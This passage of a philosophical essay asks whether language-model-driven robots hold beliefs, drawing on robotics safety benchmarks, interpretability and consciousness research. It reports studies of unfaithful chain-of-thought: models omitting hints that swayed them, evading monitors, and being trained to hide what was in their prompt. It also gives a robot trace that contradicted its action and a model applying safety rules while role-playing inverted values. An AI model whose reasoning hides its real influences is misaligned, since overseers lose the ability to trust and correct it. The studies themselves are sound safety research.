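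Google updated the orchestrator in April 2026 with *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Google, 2026) and released a new generation in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division of labour, but the action model can now control a whole humanoid body. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new orchestrator, ER 2, can reason about the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The robot therefore no longer has to pause for reasoning before it moves.

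Written reasoning may still be too slow for dodging a falling crate, which takes about a second to fall five metres. When ER 2 had to find when something important happened in a video, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough for pouring coffee, but not for dodging a crate. The Gemini robots also have lower-level safety systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions, and one of these would probably dodge the crate without writing anything. A written belief is more plausible when a robot stops work because somebody has come too close, and resumes when the area is clear. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can make a humanoid do this.

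### Safety rules in plain English

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can take rules in English as part of its input. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested lists of such rules, which they call constitutions. One rule is that the robot should avoid actions that could cause humans harm, distress or confusion, which is very close to what the worker said.

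The team generated many of the rules from pictures. A model proposed a dangerous addition to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as a chainsaw on a table. An image generator added it, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, with rules to prevent the bad ones. Later, a model looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. For example, a robot that may never injure a human being can't perform life-saving surgery, so the model amended that law to refer to minimising harm.

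The team's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model agrees with human judges about which instructions are undesirable, such as telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution and 87.7 per cent with a constitution of 128 amended rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable in the first case and whether it broke the rules in the second.

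The researchers also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly if it had one. Its agreement with people was 33.6 per cent without a constitution and 80.9 per cent with the 128 rules. So the model could apply the rules fairly well while playing a character with the opposite values. A model that correctly reports that an instruction violates a rule against hurting people has judged what the rule forbids, but it may not have judged that people should not be hurt.

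*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the benchmark, based partly on hospital injury reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models scored only 74 per cent when they had to judge how a proposed action would affect the risk.

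In another test, the models received a rule about a robot's body, such as a limit on how much it could lift, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A model can therefore be good at describing danger and much worse at choosing what to do about it. A robot might use those points to decide what to pick up, although pointing at a picture is different from moving an arm.

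These results are a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes a successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a model controlling a robot refuses tasks that break its operating limits, stops the robot in an emergency, and asks for help when it is unsure. Google reports that ER 2 follows safety instructions better than ER 1.6 and other leading models, but its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), still tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

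### Does the sentence drive the movement?

A written sentence can be an occurrent belief that explains what the robot does only if it affects the robot's movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares the action model with its thinking traces on and off. With them on, the robots made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps. This is evidence that writing a trace helps, but it doesn't show whether the content of any particular sentence matters. Producing more text also gives a model more steps of calculation, which might help even if some of the sentences were irrelevant. A better test would be to change "left hand" to "right hand" in the trace, leave everything else alone, and see which hand the robot uses.

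Jindal and colleagues give an example of a model whose written reasoning didn't match its output. The model had a rule against touching anything hot from friction and had to point to the items in a picture that met this rule. The picture showed a climbing rope, part of which was glowing and smoking. The model wrote of the glowing part, "This is the part I must avoid touching", and then pointed to it.

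The trace began with a misreading of the request, as if the user had asked for items that broke the rule, and the hot rope was the right answer to that question. The whole trace explains the mistake quite well, although the sentence about avoiding the rope may seem unrelated to the output, and someone who saw only that sentence would have predicted the opposite.

The team then trained a model to list the objects in the picture, mark each one true or false according to whether it satisfied the rule, and point to those marked true. After training on 200 examples, this model broke the rules less often than any major model in the comparison, and its written reasoning was half as long as before. The engineers chose this pattern of reasoning, but the model marked the hot rope "false" because of what was in the picture.

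*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, tests more directly whether language models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it was given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

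This is evidence that written reasoning is often incomplete, but the sentences a model writes may still affect its answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues, distinguishes reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that a model needs to reach it. When the researchers made tasks hard enough that the models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning showed what the models were doing.

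Training can also change what a model mentions, as it did when Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for not mentioning its prompt. Engineers who reward a robot for traces that sound responsible might similarly improve how the traces sound without making the robot's movements safer.

These findings suggest that we should ask, for each sentence the robot writes, whether it affects what the robot does. "Move the gripper to the left" probably does, since the action model has learned to turn simple commands like this into movements. "People should not be hurt" may have no effect, since a robot might stop for a person whether or not it had written this. So the sentences most likely to affect how the robot moves have the least to do with the worker's claim.

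### What is active inside the network

A robot might have an active state that it never puts into words, just as a cook can judge that a handle is hot without saying so. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. We explain people this way, and he thinks such explanations are likely to be central for AI too.

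Chalmers sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. An entry for our robot might show that, at seven seconds past noon, the robot wanted to stay intact and was 95 per cent confident that a crate was falling. In Pisaneschi and colleagues' simulated robot, the designers labelled such entries themselves, but a thought-logging system would have to infer a network's attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour, without such labels. He assesses several methods that might help, including probes and the model's own written reasoning.

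A complete log would contain a huge number of standing beliefs, for example that crates are solid and floors are usually flat. To show which beliefs were occurrent, the log would also have to record which states were affecting the robot at the time.

A finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) may help with this. The paper draws on global workspace theory, according to which the brain processes most information automatically and in separate places, but a small part of it enters a "workspace" that makes it available to many processes at once. You can describe the information in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it, but you can't describe most of what your brain does to keep you upright.

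The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for something similar in the company's language model Claude, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly.) MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how patterns of activity affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. It can therefore pick out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't use those words.

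The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of layers between those that first process the input and those that produce the output. MindBlog reports that the J-space has all five properties that the researchers associate with a workspace. These properties concern how the model uses information, such as whether it can report the information and reason with it.

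If a robot's controlling model had a workspace like this, and "danger" became active in it as a trolley rolled towards someone, that state would be a better candidate for an occurrent belief than a sentence copied from the robot's safety rules. It would be active at the right time and available for different uses. But an active concept is not enough for a belief, since "danger" could be active because the model represents the situation as dangerous, because it has just ruled danger out, or because somebody has used the word. A thought log would have to record which of these was the case, and whether the thought was that people are being hurt or that they shouldn't be.

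It is also unclear how far the result applies to robots. Gurnee and colleagues studied a language model, and a robot's action model might work differently. Even in people, much of what controls movement never enters the workspace, and the mechanic's detour around the pit may be an example.

### Would it have to be conscious?

Some philosophers would say that neither the sentence nor the pattern is enough, because an occurrent belief is a conscious judgment. The robot would have to experience judging that people should not be hurt. An experience of colour or a vague feeling of alarm wouldn't count. If the judgment is supposed to explain why the robot blocked the trolley, it must also have helped cause that movement.

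There is no agreed test for this, because the main theories of consciousness disagree about what a test should look for. Someone who thinks being conscious of information means having it in a global workspace could take the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on a living body would not, however closely the J-space resembled a workspace in the brain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes the cautious view that the finding shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

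The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes having information available for reasoning and speech from having an experience. The Jacobian lens can provide evidence about whether information is available, but inferring experience from that requires a further argument. Asking the robot wouldn't settle the question either, because its model learned to write from people's descriptions of their experiences and could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences itself.

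Researchers studying consciousness in people can compare a person's brain activity when she reports seeing a picture with her brain activity when she doesn't notice it. They cannot make a similar comparison in machines because there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious.

We don't have to wait for such a test if "occurrent" only means "at work", as it does for Bartlett. But if Pitt is right that beliefs are essentially conscious, we can't yet say whether the robot has any.

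### The robot that writes and the robot that acts

Suppose a loaded trolley rolls down a ramp towards a worker who is facing the other way. One robot writes "People should not be hurt" and keeps delivering its pallet. Another robot writes nothing and blocks the trolley. The silent robot also slows down at blind corners and never stacks boxes where they could fall on someone.

We shouldn't conclude much from a single failure, because the writing robot's wheels could have slipped, or its action model could have failed to carry out a good instruction. When Google's researchers analysed their system on long tasks, failures of the second kind accounted for 9 percentage points of a total failure rate of 22 per cent. So let us suppose that the writing robot ignores people in danger every day and that no such fault explains it.

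| View | The robot that writes but doesn't act | The robot that acts but doesn't write |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | Lacks most of the pattern, so at most it is in between believing and not believing | Has much of the outward pattern, but might only have a goal |
| Representationalism | Has produced a sentence with the right content, but has the belief only if a state with that content works as a belief | Has the belief only if an inner state with that content helps to guide it |
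| Interpretationism | Probably lacks the belief, because ascribing it gives the wrong predictions about what the robot will do | Has the belief only if ascribing it predicts more than ascribing a desire to keep people safe |
| Intellectualism | Has the belief if the sentence expresses a sincere judgment | Lacks the belief unless it makes the judgment silently |

The writing robot is a little like Juliet, but Juliet argues for equality, draws conclusions from it and may want to change. If the robot also criticised careless workers and wrote sensible safety plans, a dispositionalist might say that it, like Juliet, was in between believing and not believing. If it only ever wrote that one sentence, we would have no more reason to ascribe the belief to it than to a warning sign.

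A representationalist can be more willing to credit the writing robot with a belief, because a stored belief may fail to affect what someone does, as Ben's did until he saw the bridge. But she would still ask whether anything could get the robot to use its sentence. If nothing could, the sentence would be like a comment in the robot's code, which has no effect on what the program does.

You would rather work beside the silent robot, but that doesn't mean it believes that harm should be avoided. Like Winfield's robot A, it could want people to be safe without believing anything about what should be done. Schwitzgebel would credit it with at most a belief* unless it also had feelings. The case for a normative belief would be stronger if the robot held others to the same standard. It might, for example, flash a warning light at anyone who left a trolley without its brake on, even when nobody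 was near the ramp, but not at someone whose brake had failed through no fault of their own. A desire to keep people safe might explain some of this behaviour, but it would less easily explain why the robot distinguished carelessness from bad luck.

### Changing the state and watching the movement

The silent robot may have a pattern of activity that appears whenever a person is in danger. To find out whether this pattern helps produce its movements, engineers could repeat the scene with the trolley and suppress the pattern at the crucial moment. If the robot then drove past, but blocked the trolley again once they stopped suppressing the pattern, they would have good evidence that the pattern had helped cause the robot to block it. The telephone calls from Ben's wife provided the same kind of test.

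Researchers have already changed robots' movements in a similar way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking and colleagues found patterns connected with concepts such as speed and direction inside two models that control robots. Strengthening some of these patterns while the models were running, without retraining, changed how a simulated robot and a real robot arm moved. This is evidence that patterns with a recognisable meaning can affect movement, although "fast" and "up" are much simpler concepts than the idea that people should not be hurt.

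Engineers would have to rule out some more ordinary explanations before drawing a conclusion about the silent robot. Suppressing any large pattern might disrupt the robot's steering, so they should also suppress unrelated patterns of the same size. The pattern might stand for large moving objects rather than danger to people, so they should repeat the experiment with an empty ramp. If suppressing the pattern made no difference, a separate collision-avoidance system might have taken over.

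Even a clear result wouldn't tell the engineers whether the pattern was a belief or a goal, since changing the blue robot's ranking of outcomes also changed what it did. They could tell the two apart by giving the silent robot a different job, such as filming accidents for a training video with dummies in place of people. If the pattern were a belief that the trolley was about to hit someone on the ramp, the robot should be able to use it to aim the camera. If it were a desire to prevent the collision, it should make the robot block the trolley, even though that would spoil the film.

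A belief that people should not be hurt should play a part both when the robot blocks a trolley and when it flashes its light at a careless worker. If suppressing one pattern stopped both the blocking and the warnings but left the robot able to predict where the trolley would go, the engineers would have found something that worked much more like a normative belief than anything in the Bristol robots. They still wouldn't know whether the robot was conscious of it.
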